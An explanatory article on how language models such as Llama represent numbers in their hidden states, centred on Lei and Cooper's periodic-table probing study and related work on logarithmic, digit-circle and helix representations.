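# Why middle layers of language models encode numerical structure and later layers make it discrete

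## How a language model holds a number and writes it as a token

A large language model continues text by assigning a probability to every piece of text that could come next, given the text so far. Software around the model picks one piece, appends it and runs the model again. Numbers are generated the same way as words. When "The atomic number of Mg is" is completed with "12", the atomic number of magnesium, the software has picked "12" from a long list that also includes "13", "the" and a comma.

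Before a language model writes a number as a token, it seems to represent the number more like a quantity. The model computes long lists of numbers, layer after layer. A simple statistical readout of the lists from around the halfway point recovers roughly how large the coming number is, but often confuses neighbouring values. Near the end of the computation, this confusion almost disappears. *Do Llamas understand the periodic table?* (Lei and Cooper, 2025) reports the clearest case, in Meta's open Llama models.

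### From prompt to output

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, and passes the model only their numeric identifiers. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", with the identifiers 359, 71 and 66291.

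For each identifier the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers whose values it learned in training. In the largest GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the list has 1,600 entries and the vocabulary 50,257 tokens, according to the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*. The list then passes through the layers, and each layer does two things to it. An attention step lets every token position collect information from earlier positions, so that the position of "is" can pick up that the sentence concerns Mg and asks for an atomic number. A feedforward network then transforms the list at each position separately. Both steps add their result to what was there before:

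new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feedforward output

The formula leaves out some rescaling. The hidden state is the list of numbers the model holds at one token position after one layer. Researchers also call it the residual stream at that point, because each layer adds to a running sum.

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and Llama 3.1 70B has 80. The middle layers are those around halfway through a model, near layer 40 in the larger one, and the later layers are roughly the last third. A token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it, so the last token of the prompt is the only one where the model can combine information from the whole prompt, and the model predicts the next token from there. Lei and Cooper therefore took most of their readings at the last token.

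After the final layer comes the unembedding, a matrix that turns the final hidden state into one score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits. A function named softmax then turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit z and dividing by the total:

p(token) = exp(z of that token) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

Suppose "12" has a logit of 9, "11" and "13" each have a logit of 6, and all other tokens have negligible probability. A logit higher by 3 makes one token about 20 times as probable as another, so "12" receives about 91% of the probability and "11" and "13" receive about 4.5% each.

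This procedure never returns a magnitude. The vocabulary has entries for "12" and "13" but none for "a little over 12". If the hidden state does not clearly distinguish between neighbouring numbers, the model can only spread probability over several tokens, and the software must still pick one.

### Numbers as tokens

The tokenizer determines how much of a number the model chooses with each token. Llama 2 splits every number into single digits (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*), so it writes 12 in two runs, first "1" and then "2". For the first run, the hidden state has to settle only that the number starts with 1, as 1, 10 and 19 also do. Llama 3 has a separate token for each number below 1000. These tokens are part of a vocabulary of 128,000, compared with 32,000 in Llama 2, according to Willison in *Andrej Karpathy's Llama 3 review*. Llama 3 splits longer numbers into groups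 of three digits from the left, so 12345 becomes "123" and "45".

Both conventions remain in use. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) lists Google's PaLM, the early Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen as using single-digit tokens. It lists OpenAI's recent open models and the newer Llamas as having a token for every number of one to three digits. Older tokenizers had no special rule for numbers and gave tokens to whatever strings were frequent in their training text, so 710 could have its own token while 711 did not, as Singh and Strouse mention in *Tokenization counts* (2024).

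*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) counts the tokens that five model families need for numbers on either side of a change in length:

| Number | Llama 3 | Gemma and Qwen | Mistral and Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 99 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The extra token for Mistral and Phi is a leading space. Llama 3 is convenient for studying how a model selects a value because each atomic number is one token, so selecting that token determines the whole number.

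*IGC* (2025), a paper about attaching a calculator to Llama 3.1 8B, notes that the model's number tokens contain only digits. A space before a number is therefore a separate token, so a Llama 3 model that continues "The atomic number of Mg is" with normal spacing writes the space first and then "12". If the prompt already ends in a space, "12" is the next token. Lei and Cooper's article prints its prompts without the final space, while their earlier preprint, *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs* (2025), prints them with it. The final space determines whether the prompt's last hidden state is one step or two steps before the number, and any explanation that appeals to the preparation of the next token depends on this difference.

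### Probes and their scores

The entries of a hidden state aren't labeled with what they represent, so researchers train a second, much smaller model, called a probe, to find out whether a property such as "atomic number 12" can be read from them. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines a probe as a function from the representation at some layer to a chosen property. The language model's weights stay fixed while the probe learns from its hidden states. A linear probe can only multiply each entry of the hidden state by a weight and add up the results.

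A regression probe predicts a quantity. From the hidden state at the end of the magnesium prompt, it might return 11.7. A classification probe computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. To predict magnesium's period, which is its row in the periodic table, the probe computes a score for each row, and it is correct if row 3 scores highest.

The usual score for regression is R², the share of the variance in the quantity that the probe predicts. With y for the true values, ŷ for the predictions and ȳ for the mean of the true values,

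R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one that always guesses the mean has an R² of 0. R² measures error relative to the spread of the data, so a probe can score well while confusing nearby numbers. The whole numbers from 1 to 50 have a variance of about 208. A probe that misses every one of them by two, reading 12 as 10 or 14, has a mean squared error of 4 and still scores 0.98.

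Even the model's own number tokens do not lie on a perfect line. In their preprint, Lei and Cooper used the unembedding to estimate the final hidden state that would produce each token from "1" to "50", then fitted a linear model to predict the numbers from those states. The fit had an R² of 0.98, and they conclude that we should not expect any probe to reach 1.

Classification is scored by accuracy, the share of correct answers, so 45 right out of 50 is 0.9. Accuracy ignores how far off a wrong answer is. Predicting 13 when the answer is 12 lowers accuracy as much as predicting 47 does, whereas the R² formula squares each error, so the first contributes 1 and the second 1,225.

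A confusion matrix shows which classes a probe mistakes for which, while accuracy gives only the share of correct predictions. It has one row for each true class and one column for each predicted class, so correct predictions fall on the diagonal. Suppose a probe is given eleven prompts about magnesium, whose atomic number is 12, and predicts 12 for seven of them, 11 for two and 13 for two. The errors in the row for 12 are then right beside the diagonal. If they were scattered along the row, accuracy would still be 0.64, but the errors would suggest a very different structure in the hidden states.

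All these scores mean little when computed on the examples that trained the probe. A hidden state in a Llama model has thousands of entries, and a probe with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred examples even if the hidden states contain no information about the property. To guard against this, Lei and Cooper used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the data into five parts, trained the probe on four, tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. Each property had 550 prompts (50 elements in 11 sentence templates), so each round trained on 440 and tested on 110.

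Other studies hold out data differently. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) trains a regression probe for the logarithm of a number at each of the 32 layers of Mistral-7B, then chooses the best layer on one held-out set and scores it on another. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), which examines how models track random processes, trains its probe on 1,000 token positions and tests it on 4,000. It repeats the fit with shuffled and random targets to measure how well a probe scores when there is no real relationship to find.

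### Present, readable, used

A high score on held-out data shows that a linear model can read the information from the hidden state. The information's presence alone would be a weak finding, because the token "Mg" already determines the atomic number, 12. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which proposed linear probes for studying neural networks, explains that a layer cannot add information about the input, but features from deeper layers work better with a linear classifier. In a language model, this limit applies to the prompt as a whole, since attention can bring new information to a single position. When a probe improves with depth, it is usually because the network has rearranged the information into a form that is easier for a linear model to read.

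A probe can decode a property from the hidden state even if the model doesn't use that property. Researchers train the probe after the model, and the probe doesn't affect the model's predictions. The property may be decodable because it correlates with something the model needs, or because it is a leftover that no later layer uses. Belinkov reviews experiments with mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted hidden states in the direction that a probe indicated, and their model got better at matching verbs to subjects on sentences built to test it. Elazar and colleagues removed grammatical properties from hidden states by removing every direction that a linear probe could use, and found that a property probes had decoded very well could matter little for the model's predictions. Linear probes have other weaknesses, some of which directly affect comparisons between layers.

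### The logit lens and activation patching

The logit lens needs no training. It applies the unembedding to an earlier layer's hidden state, as if the model stopped there, and shows which token it would output. This can work because every layer adds to the same running sum, which tends to keep hidden states in a common format from one layer to the next. For GPT-2, *interpreting GPT* reports that the eventual output often ranked near the top by the middle of the network, and that the remaining layers refined the prediction.

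Number tokens can become likely outputs at later layers than other tokens do. In their preprint, Lei and Cooper gave Llama 3 8B the prompt "The atomic number of Mg is ", including the final space, and recorded the layers at which each output token ranked among the 50 most probable. Spaces and words such as "and" entered the top 50 fairly early, while "12" entered it only much deeper in the network.

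The earlier layers may still contain information about 12, because the logit lens detects information only when it already has the form of an output token. *interpreting GPT* gives an example of what the lens misses. Given a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low until the last layers. The model must have kept some trace of the word until then, in a form that the unembedding does not translate. A regression probe can detect information in such a form, so the two methods may give different results for the same hidden state without either being wrong.

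Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state, by changing or replacing that state during a run and observing the output. For example, a researcher could run the prompt for aluminium, element 13, save the hidden state at the last token after layer 20, and insert it at the same place in the run for magnesium, element 12. If the model now writes "13", the layers after the 20th take the answer from that state. If it still writes "12", they get the answer from somewhere else, perhaps from earlier positions that were not patched.

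Swapping the whole hidden state doesn't show which part of it changed the output, because the state from the aluminium prompt also carries everything else the model has gathered about aluminium. For a more selective swap, Lei and Cooper calculated what the hidden state for an element should be from its place in the periodic table and from the hidden states of the other elements. They inserted the result at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 70B and checked which number the model produced.

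Suppose a regression probe at layer 40 predicts 12.4 for magnesium's atomic number, while a classification probe trained on hidden states from the same layer repeatedly predicts 11 or 13. Why might a layer encode that a value is about 12 without separating 12 from 11 and 13?

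## The periodic-table experiment in Llama models

Lei and Cooper found this kind of mismatch when they trained both types of probe on hidden states from the same prompts. They report accuracies for an element's row and column in the periodic table, not for its atomic number. The equivalent of reading 12 as 11 or 13 is therefore placing magnesium, which is in row 3, in row 2 or row 4.

The study appeared in October 2025 in *Digital Discovery*, a journal of the Royal Society of Chemistry. Lei and Cooper wanted to know whether Llama models store facts about the elements separately or in an arrangement that resembles the periodic table. As part of the study, they compared regression with classification, and they say they were the first to do so.

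### Three models and fifty elements

The experiment used Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, which have about 7, 8 and 70 billion weights. The two Llama 3.1 models share a tokenizer, which differs from Llama 2's.

Lei and Cooper used only the first 50 elements, from hydrogen to tin, because in early trials a 7B Llama model sometimes got facts about heavier elements wrong, presumably because those elements are rarer in its training text. Such errors would distort the measurement. If a model had learned the wrong column for an element, a probe would be marked wrong even if it read the hidden state perfectly.

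The 11 sentence templates for each property stop just before the answer, as in "The atomic number of Al is" and "Al's atomic number is". Lei and Cooper saved the last token's hidden state after every layer for all 550 prompts, or 44,000 hidden states per property in the 70B model. Because the wording varies, the 11 hidden states for one element differ in ways unrelated to the answer, and a good probe's output must not depend on those differences.

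The regression probes predicted atomic number, atomic mass, electronegativity (how strongly an atom attracts the electrons in a chemical bond), period and group. The classification probes predicted period, group and category (the kind of element, such as metal or non-metal).

### Why period and group suit the question

A period is a row of the periodic table and a group is a column. Atomic numbers increase from left to right across each row and continue in the row below. Magnesium, number 12, is in period 3 and group 2. The next element, aluminium, is also in period 3 but belongs to group 13, because the table leaves a gap there for metals found only in the longer rows below. The first 50 elements fill four rows and most of a fifth, and include members of all 18 groups.

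Both properties can be treated as numbers or as labels. Period 3 lies between periods 2 and 4, so a regression probe can be trained to predict the value 3. It is also a set of eight elements, so a classification probe can be trained to distinguish them from elements in other periods. The two probes use the same prompts, hidden states and correct answers, and differ only in the readout.

The other properties do not suit both regression and classification. Atomic mass and electronegativity have decimal values and no natural classes, while metals and non-metals are classes with no numerical order. If Lei and Cooper had compared a regression on atomic mass with a classification of metals, any difference could have come from the properties rather than the type of task.

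Period (row) and group (column) also relate to atomic number differently. As atomic number rises, the period increases after elements 2, 10, 18 and 36 and otherwise stays the same. A rough atomic number is therefore enough to find the period of most elements, though it would fail near a change, as between argon (element 18, period 3) and potassium (element 19, period 4). The group starts again with every period, so argon is in group 18 and potassium in group 1. A rough atomic number helps much less in finding the group, so a probe that predicts the group well must be using something else in the hidden state.

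### The two probes

The regression probe has one list of weights, and the classification probe has one per class, so 5 for period and 18 for group. Lei and Cooper trained both with linear support vector methods, using a separate probe for every layer, and scored them all by five-fold cross-validation. Unlike ordinary least squares, support vector regression ignores errors smaller than a set tolerance and penalises larger ones in proportion to the excess. For classification, a support vector machine places the boundary between classes so that the gap on either side is as wide as possible, and it penalises training examples that fall inside the gap or on the wrong side.

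### A map of the hidden states

Before probing, they used t-SNE to map the 70B model's hidden states for the atomic-number prompts. t-SNE places high-dimensional points on a flat map and is designed to keep close neighbours together. After layer 1, the points cluster by template, so each cluster contains the same sentence filled in with 50 different elements. After layer 50, they cluster by element, with all 11 templates in each cluster. After layer 80, the last layer, they still cluster by element, but the points within each cluster are more spread out.

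The first change fits the idea that the middle layers encode which element the prompt concerns, whatever the wording. The second is harder to reconcile with a simple account of sharpening, in which each class contracts towards a point. Neighbouring classes can still become easier to separate as they spread, if the distance between them grows faster or they spread in directions a probe does not use. The maps cannot show whether this happens, because t-SNE distorts distances and cluster sizes and its results depend on its settings. Lei and Cooper present the maps only as an aid to intuition.

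Their preprint also offers preliminary evidence about when information reaches the last token. Using period and group prompts in Llama 3 8B, Lei and Cooper averaged the attention that the final "is" pays to each earlier token. In the middle layers, attention concentrated on the words for the element and the property. In the later layers, except the very last, it was spread more evenly. This suggests that the last position has already collected the question and the element's name by the middle of the network, so a later gain in accuracy would come more from further processing than from new information. The evidence is weak because an average over all attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention step) can hide a single head that carries important information. Lei and Cooper also report higher entropy in the middle layers, which normally means that attention is more spread out,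 and they do not reconcile this with the concentration.

### Regression finds little to explain

Lei and Cooper report that regression probes for the numerical properties had high R² in the middle layers, sometimes higher than in the final layers, and plot the scores beside a random baseline. They conclude that the models encode the numerical facts well before the output stage. They also cite earlier work by Meng and colleagues, who traced the recall of facts in GPT models to feedforward steps in the middle layers.

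R² is high both in the middle layers and at the end, so this evidence alone gives little reason to explain the later layers separately. The February 2025 preprint includes regression probes but no classification probes. In it, Lei and Cooper say that later layers shift towards the patterns of language and separate one property from another, such as group from atomic number. The evidence that later layers also separate neighbouring values of a single property comes from the classification results in the journal article, which Lei and Cooper submitted in August 2025.

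*Do Llamas See the Periodic Table in 3D?*, a version of the study for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, also states in its abstract that deeper layers sharpen categorical distinctions. It reports the same research, so it is not a replication.

### Classification finds a large change

The classification probes gave very different results for the middle layers. The table compares the approximate accuracies that Lei and Cooper report with the accuracy of a classifier that always predicts the most common class among the 50 elements.

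| Property | Always naming the most common class | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 0.36 | about 0.7 | about 1.0 |
| Group | 0.10 | about 0.6 | about 1.0 |

Of the 50 elements, 18 are in row 4, the most common period, and five are in column 1, the most common group (hydrogen, lithium, sodium, potassium and rubidium). Always guessing the most common value would therefore give the right period for 18 elements and the right group for five. For each property, the middle layers close a little over half the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, and the later layers close the rest.

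Lei and Cooper give these figures as a general description, without saying which model they describe. The figures cannot apply to all three models, because Llama 2 7B never comes near 1.0 on group.

For clearly distinct non-numerical classes, such as metals and non-metals, the middle layers did as well as the final layers, and sometimes better. The middle layers' difficulty therefore seems to be with classes that have close numerical neighbours, rather than with classes in general. However, telling metals from non-metals is also a coarser task than choosing among 18 columns, which may explain part of the difference.

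This result also limits how much the discrete output can explain. The answer to a prompt about an element's category is a word, which is as discrete a token as "3". If being closer to a discrete output were enough to improve classification in the later layers, classification of categories should improve there too. Lei and Cooper's explanation is still compatible with the result if the middle layers have already separated metals from non-metals, leaving no room for improvement in the later layers. The explanation then depends on how well the middle layers separate the classes as well as on the output.

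### The errors fall near the right answer

In the confusion matrix for layer 40 of the 70B model, most errors are near the diagonal, so when the probe was wrong, it usually chose a class close to the correct one. Lei and Cooper take this as further evidence that the middle layers contain a coherent numerical structure with blurred boundaries between classes.

How strong this evidence is depends on the number of classes. With five periods, if a probe picked its wrong answers at random, about 42% of them would land on an adjacent row, so finding most errors nearby would be only mildly surprising. With 18 groups, only about 11% would land on an adjacent column, so the same finding would be strong evidence of order.

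Even then, the order may not be that of the group numbers. Iron and cobalt are in groups 8 and 9, but they also have consecutive atomic numbers, 26 and 27, and similar chemistry. If chemically similar elements had similar hidden states, the model would make many of the same errors as it would if it represented the group number as a quantity.

Near misses barely lower R² for group number because its variance over the first 50 elements is large, about 32.7. Suppose a readout gets 60% of the elements right and misses the others by one column. Its mean squared error is 0.4, and its R² is 1 − 0.4/32.7, or about 0.99. If the wrong 40% of its predictions were instead scattered over the table at random, R² would fall to roughly 0.15.

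Off-by-one errors lower R² more for period than for group, because the variance of period is only about 1.34. A readout that misses 30% of the elements by one row has an R² of about 0.78. R² therefore reflects almost none of the classification errors for group, but it should reflect some of them for period.

### Llama 2 and its digits

Llama 2 7B splits numbers into single-digit tokens. Its accuracy on group stayed below 0.4, while Llama 3.1 8B's was above 0.8, but the two models did about equally well in regression on group. Lei and Cooper suggest that the single-digit tokens may be responsible for Llama 2's low accuracy, because they could make its representation of an upcoming 12 hard to distinguish from that of an upcoming 1.

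The distribution of the elements makes this plausible. The column numbers 1 and 10 to 18 begin with the digit 1, and those columns contain 32 of the 50 elements. If a hidden state encoded only the first digit, the best possible classifier would correctly label the 18 elements in columns 2 to 9. For the other 32, it would do best to always predict column 1, which is correct for five of them. Its accuracy would be 0.46, not far above what Lei and Cooper found.

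But Llama 2's hidden states must contain more than the first digit. With that digit alone, no readout of the group could reach an R² above about 0.43, and Llama 2 matched Llama 3.1 8B in regression. Llama 2 therefore seems to keep a fair estimate of the group without separating 12 from 13, which it does not need to do until it has written the "1". This fits the idea that the next token determines which values a model separates, and it is probably the most specific support for the output explanation in these results.

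If this explanation is right, Llama 2 should have no special difficulty with period, because the row numbers 1 to 5 are single digits in both tokenizers. Lei and Cooper mention a shortfall only for group, which is consistent with this.

But the two models differ in more than their tokenizers. Llama 3.1 8B is newer, and Meta trained it on far more text, so it may have learned the columns more exactly. Similar regression scores do not rule this out, because errors of one column barely lower R² for group. Researchers would need two models that differ only in their tokenizers to isolate the tokenizer's effect.

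There is no sign that single-digit tokens leave Llama 2 with a poor representation of numbers in general. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* used a linear probe to judge which of two numbers in different notations was larger. The probe was right 98.4% of the time with hidden states from Llama 2 7B and 94.8% of the time with those from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. When the models had to state the answer, they were right only 50.8% and 55.1% of the time, close to chance. However, the numbers being compared appeared in the prompt, whereas the model has to recall an element's column from training. Comparing two numbers also does not usually require their exact values.

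### Measurement and conjecture

Lei and Cooper claim that the middle layers contain numerical structure but blur the boundaries between classes, and that later layers sharpen these boundaries to prepare a discrete output.

The evidence for numerical structure is the most direct. Regression probes predict the properties well on held-out prompts, and the classification errors at layer 40 cluster near the correct class. There is also some evidence that the model uses this structure. When Lei and Cooper inserted calculated hidden states at layer 20, many of the answers were close to the intended atomic number.

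The claim about blurred boundaries goes beyond what Lei and Cooper measured. Their linear support vector machine misclassified about 30% of the prompts for period and 40% for group. Blurred boundaries in the hidden states would cause such errors, but so would clear, nonlinear boundaries.

Lei and Cooper measured the sharpening as a rise in accuracy to about 1.0, but their account of its purpose is a conjecture. They mostly present it that way, writing that the result "aligns with intuition" because later layers prepare for discrete tokens, and that these layers "might be shaped by the expected output tokens". They also write that processing in later layers is "required" to sharpen the boundaries and support accurate classification. That claim is too strong, because probes alone cannot show that the model needs sharper classes.

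They follow up on the conjecture by varying the form of the prompt, probing for properties that the prompt does not mention, and applying the logit lens. None of these tests measures the accuracy of period or group classification while changing only the output the model has to produce. The accuracies would look the same if the middle layers had only an estimate of the period or group and the later layers computed the exact value.

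## What it means for a layer to encode numerical structure

Whether a layer has only an estimate of a number depends partly on how it arranges the hidden states for different numbers. Lei and Cooper describe the arrangement in the middle layers as numerical structure, meaning that numbers close in value have hidden states that lie close together, and a probe can recover the numbers' order. Researchers have found several arrangements in language models, each of which places different pairs of numbers close together.

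### Five ways to arrange 9, 10, 11 and 19

If a layer represents numbers along a straight line, the hidden state for a number n is h(n) = c + n·v, where c is a fixed starting point and v is a fixed direction. The distance between two hidden states is then proportional to the difference between their numbers, so 9 is as far from 10 as 99 is from 100.

With logarithmic spacing, h(n) = c + log₂(n)·v, so the distance between two numbers depends on their ratio. The distance from 9 to 10 is the same as from 90 to 100, and about ten times the distance from 99 to 100.

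Digit circles represent each digit of a number separately. Digit t sits at the point (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)), so the ten digits are evenly spaced around the circle, with 0 following 9. The number 19 needs two circles, one with the tens digit at 1 and one with the units digit at 9.

A helix places each whole number n along a line and around one or more circles. The line gives the coordinate n, and each circle adds the coordinates cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), where T is the circle's period. With one circle of period 10, the helix resembles a spiral staircase that makes a full turn every ten steps, so 19 is directly above 9.

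The last arrangement is based on the edit distance between numbers written as text, regardless of their value. Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. By this measure, "9" is closer to "19" (one insertion) than to "10" (two edits).

The table gives the distance between each pair of numbers in every arrangement. For the digit circles, 9 is written as 09. Every circle has a radius of 1, and the helix has a single circle of period 10 and rises by 0.1 per number. The units differ, so distances are comparable only within a column.

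| Pair | Line | Logarithm | Digit circles | Helix | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 10 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 2 |
| 10 and 11 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 9 and 11 | 2 | 0.29 | 1.33 | 1.19 | 2 |
| 11 and 19 | 8 | 0.79 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 1 |
| 10 and 19 | 9 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 1.09 | 1 |
| 9 and 19 | 10 | 1.08 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1 |

On the line and the logarithmic scale, 10 is close to 9 and 11 and far from 19. On the digit circles, 10 is equally close to 11 and 19, and farther from 9. On this helix, 9 is closer to 19 than to 11. By edit distance, 19 is the only one of these numbers that is close to 9.

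Only the line and the logarithmic scale fully fit the definition of numerical structure. The helix's line keeps numbers in order, but its circles place some distant numbers close together. A hidden state could also contain several of these arrangements at once, in different directions, so evidence for one is not evidence against the others.

The arrangement affects which errors a probe makes. If a line covers the numbers from 1 to 50, the step from 12 to 13 is about a fiftieth of its length, so a little noise is enough to make the probe confuse the two. On a circle for the units digit, the same step is a tenth of a full turn.

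### The value or its logarithm

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2025) gave Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral-7B addition questions containing numbers of two to ten digits. They trained linear regression probes to recover each number from the model's activations at its last digit. R² was high at every layer, including the first, and dropped slightly in the late layers. In Llama 2 7B, the probe at layer 0 mostly sorted the numbers by length. The probe's predictions were very close to the true values at layer 10 and noisy again at layer 30.

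The probes were much less precise than you would expect from their R². At every layer, fewer than half of their predictions came within 1% of the true number, a margin of less than 1 for a two-digit number but tens of millions for most ten-digit numbers. Because the numbers span nine orders of magnitude, their base-2 logarithms have a variance of about 74, so even a probe with an R² of 0.999 would typically be off by about 20%.

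"Linearly" in the paper's title describes the probe, not the spacing of the numbers. Zhu and colleagues trained their probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number because the plain values varied too widely for a stable regression. They did not test whether the plain values would have fitted better or worse. Small neural networks did no better than the linear probes, which suggests that the hidden states encode the logarithm almost linearly.

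*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* shows that such a scale can be coarse. In Mistral-7B, the best probe had a median error of 2.3% on synthetic questions and 19% on scientific papers. When two numbers differed by less than about 15%, comparing the probes' predictions identified the larger one no better than chance.

A probe trained on the correct values can obscure the spacing, because training picks the direction that best fits those values. *Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) therefore also uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the hidden states vary most and doesn't use the values. The prompts led the model to repeat a number. Along the main direction in Mistral-7B, the groups of numbers around successive powers of ten were about equally far apart, as logarithmic spacing requires. In Llama 2 7B, the larger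 numbers were even more compressed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the numbers were barely in order (a rank correlation of 0.41).

Part of this pattern may come from the length of the numbers. AlQuabeh and colleagues ran the same test on random letter strings of the same lengths. In Mistral-7B and Pythia-2.8B, another open model, the strings were also ordered by length and assigned letter values, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

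*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) provides the most consistent evidence for logarithmic spacing. Weber's law, from the psychology of perception, is that the smallest difference people notice between two quantities is proportional to their size. Similarly, a fixed distance on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a difference proportional to the size of the quantities. Cacioli placed 26 numbers from 1 to 1000 in short sentences, recorded the hidden state at each number's last token in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and measured the distance between every pair of hidden states. Cacioli repeated the procedure with durations and lengths, using units such as minutes and kilometres.

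Differences in logarithm fitted these distances better than plain differences in all 96 cases (two models, three kinds of quantity and 16 layers). In Llama's best layers, they explained 83–88% of the variance in the distances, compared with 14–32% for plain differences. Cacioli also checked whether the models were merely grouping numbers by length. Log-magnitude accounted for 55–63% of the variance on its own, and the number of digits for 8–15%.

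The 16 layers are the second half of each model, so the count of 96 doesn't cover the first half. Every number above 10 in the test except 15 ends in zero, so the test includes no pair like 11 and 12 and can't settle the question of close neighbours. The test also controls for how many digits a number has but not for which digits they are, so it cannot rule out digit circles.

Cacioli argues that the result resolves a contradiction between studies that found logarithmic spacing and the linear encoding that Zhu and colleagues reported, because linear probes can succeed when a smooth logarithmic curve is almost straight over short stretches. Cacioli also says that Zhu and colleagues found that a linear target worked better than a logarithmic one, but the logarithm was the only target they used. A simpler explanation for why the findings are compatible is that a linear probe for the logarithm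 should work if hidden states are spaced logarithmically.

The argument from short stretches would not have been enough anyway, because it weakens as the range of numbers widens. Suppose a hidden state encoded only the logarithm of n, and a linear probe had to predict n. Its R² would be about 0.999 for numbers from 40 to 50 and 0.83 for numbers from 1 to 50, but only about 0.3 for numbers like those in the addition questions. Linear and logarithmic scales are harder to tell apart in Lei and Cooper's data because no atomic number there exceeds 50.

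The findings are compatible but different. A successful probe shows that one direction in the hidden states tracks the logarithm, even if that direction accounts for little of the total variation. Cacioli's distances reflect every direction, but they do not identify which coordinates produce them. Cacioli acknowledges that any smooth compression of large numbers would give similar correlations.

### Circles for digits

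*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) begins with the mistakes Llama 3 8B makes in addition. When the correct sum was 833, the model was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. Across problems with four to eight numbers to add, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last. If the model encoded each number as a noisy value on a line, its wrong answers would instead be slightly above or below the correct one.

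They then trained a circular probe for each digit of the numbers up to 2,000. The probe uses two linear readouts as the coordinates of a point, and the point's angle gives the digit. On held-out numbers, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over layers 3 onward. For digits in other bases, accuracy was mostly below 20%, though it reached about 70% in base 5. Llama 3's tokenizer does not split numbers below 1000, so it cannot have supplied their separate digits.

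A single circle with 2,000 positions, one for each number, gave the correct number less than 1% of the time. Levy and Geva conclude that models represent digits and may not store the value directly. But the comparison favours digits, because neighbours are 36 degrees apart on a circle of ten and only 0.18 degrees apart on a circle of 2,000. A five-degree error would still give the correct digit on the smaller circle, but the wrong number on the larger one. A hidden state could therefore contain a rough value alongside the digits and still fail this test.

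Researchers tested whether Llama 3 8B uses the circles by moving one digit half a turn at layer 3 while the model worked on prompts such as "375+0=". Moving the tens digit should change the answer to 325. The model produced the intended number in 10–15% of cases, depending on the digit, compared with less than 1% when they moved the hidden state along a linear value direction instead. The circles thus have some effect on the answer, but most attempts failed. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) attributes the low precision of earlier results to inadequate probes.

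### A helix in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both a line and circles in how GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, represents numbers. They ran the model on the numbers from 0 to 360, each a single token, and examined the hidden states after the first layer. Parts of these states repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, forming the circles. The line appeared from 0 to 99, where the states' position along their main direction of variation rose almost linearly with the number. This trend broke sharply at 100, which suggests that GPT-J arranges three-digit numbers differently.

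They described the numbers below 100 with one line and four circles:

h(n) = C · [n, cos(2πn/2), sin(2πn/2), …, cos(2πn/100), sin(2πn/100)]

The helix combines a line with four circles, of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and the matrix C, fitted by regression, converts these nine coordinates into a hidden state. The period-2 circle separates odd from even numbers, and the period-10 circle follows the last digit. The line and the period-100 circle indicate approximate size. Unlike a representation with a separate circle for each digit, the helix has no sudden change of tens digit between 9 and 10, because all its parts vary smoothly with the whole number.

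Helices also fit the hidden states of Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. When Kantamneni and Tegmark patched fitted states into GPT-J during addition, the circles alone worked almost as well as the full helix. On whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the hidden states, so it probably does not capture everything the model encodes about a number.

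A helix could encode a rough value and an exact one at the same time. A regression probe would mainly pick up the helix's line, while its circles would separate 12 from 13. A linear classification probe can use those circles because a straight boundary can separate any one point on a circle from the others. If layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B had a clear circle for the coming group number, Lei and Cooper's classifier should have been able to use it. Its errors suggest that any such circle was faint at that layer, or that 440 training prompts were too few to find it.

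### Numbers as strings

Models also treat numbers as similar when they share written digits. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025) asked six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. On average, a logarithmic measure of numerical distance explained 61% of the variance in the ratings, edit distance explained 21%, and the two together explained 73%. Labelling the numbers as strings raised the share explained by edit distance to 31%, and labelling them as integers reduced it to about 16%.

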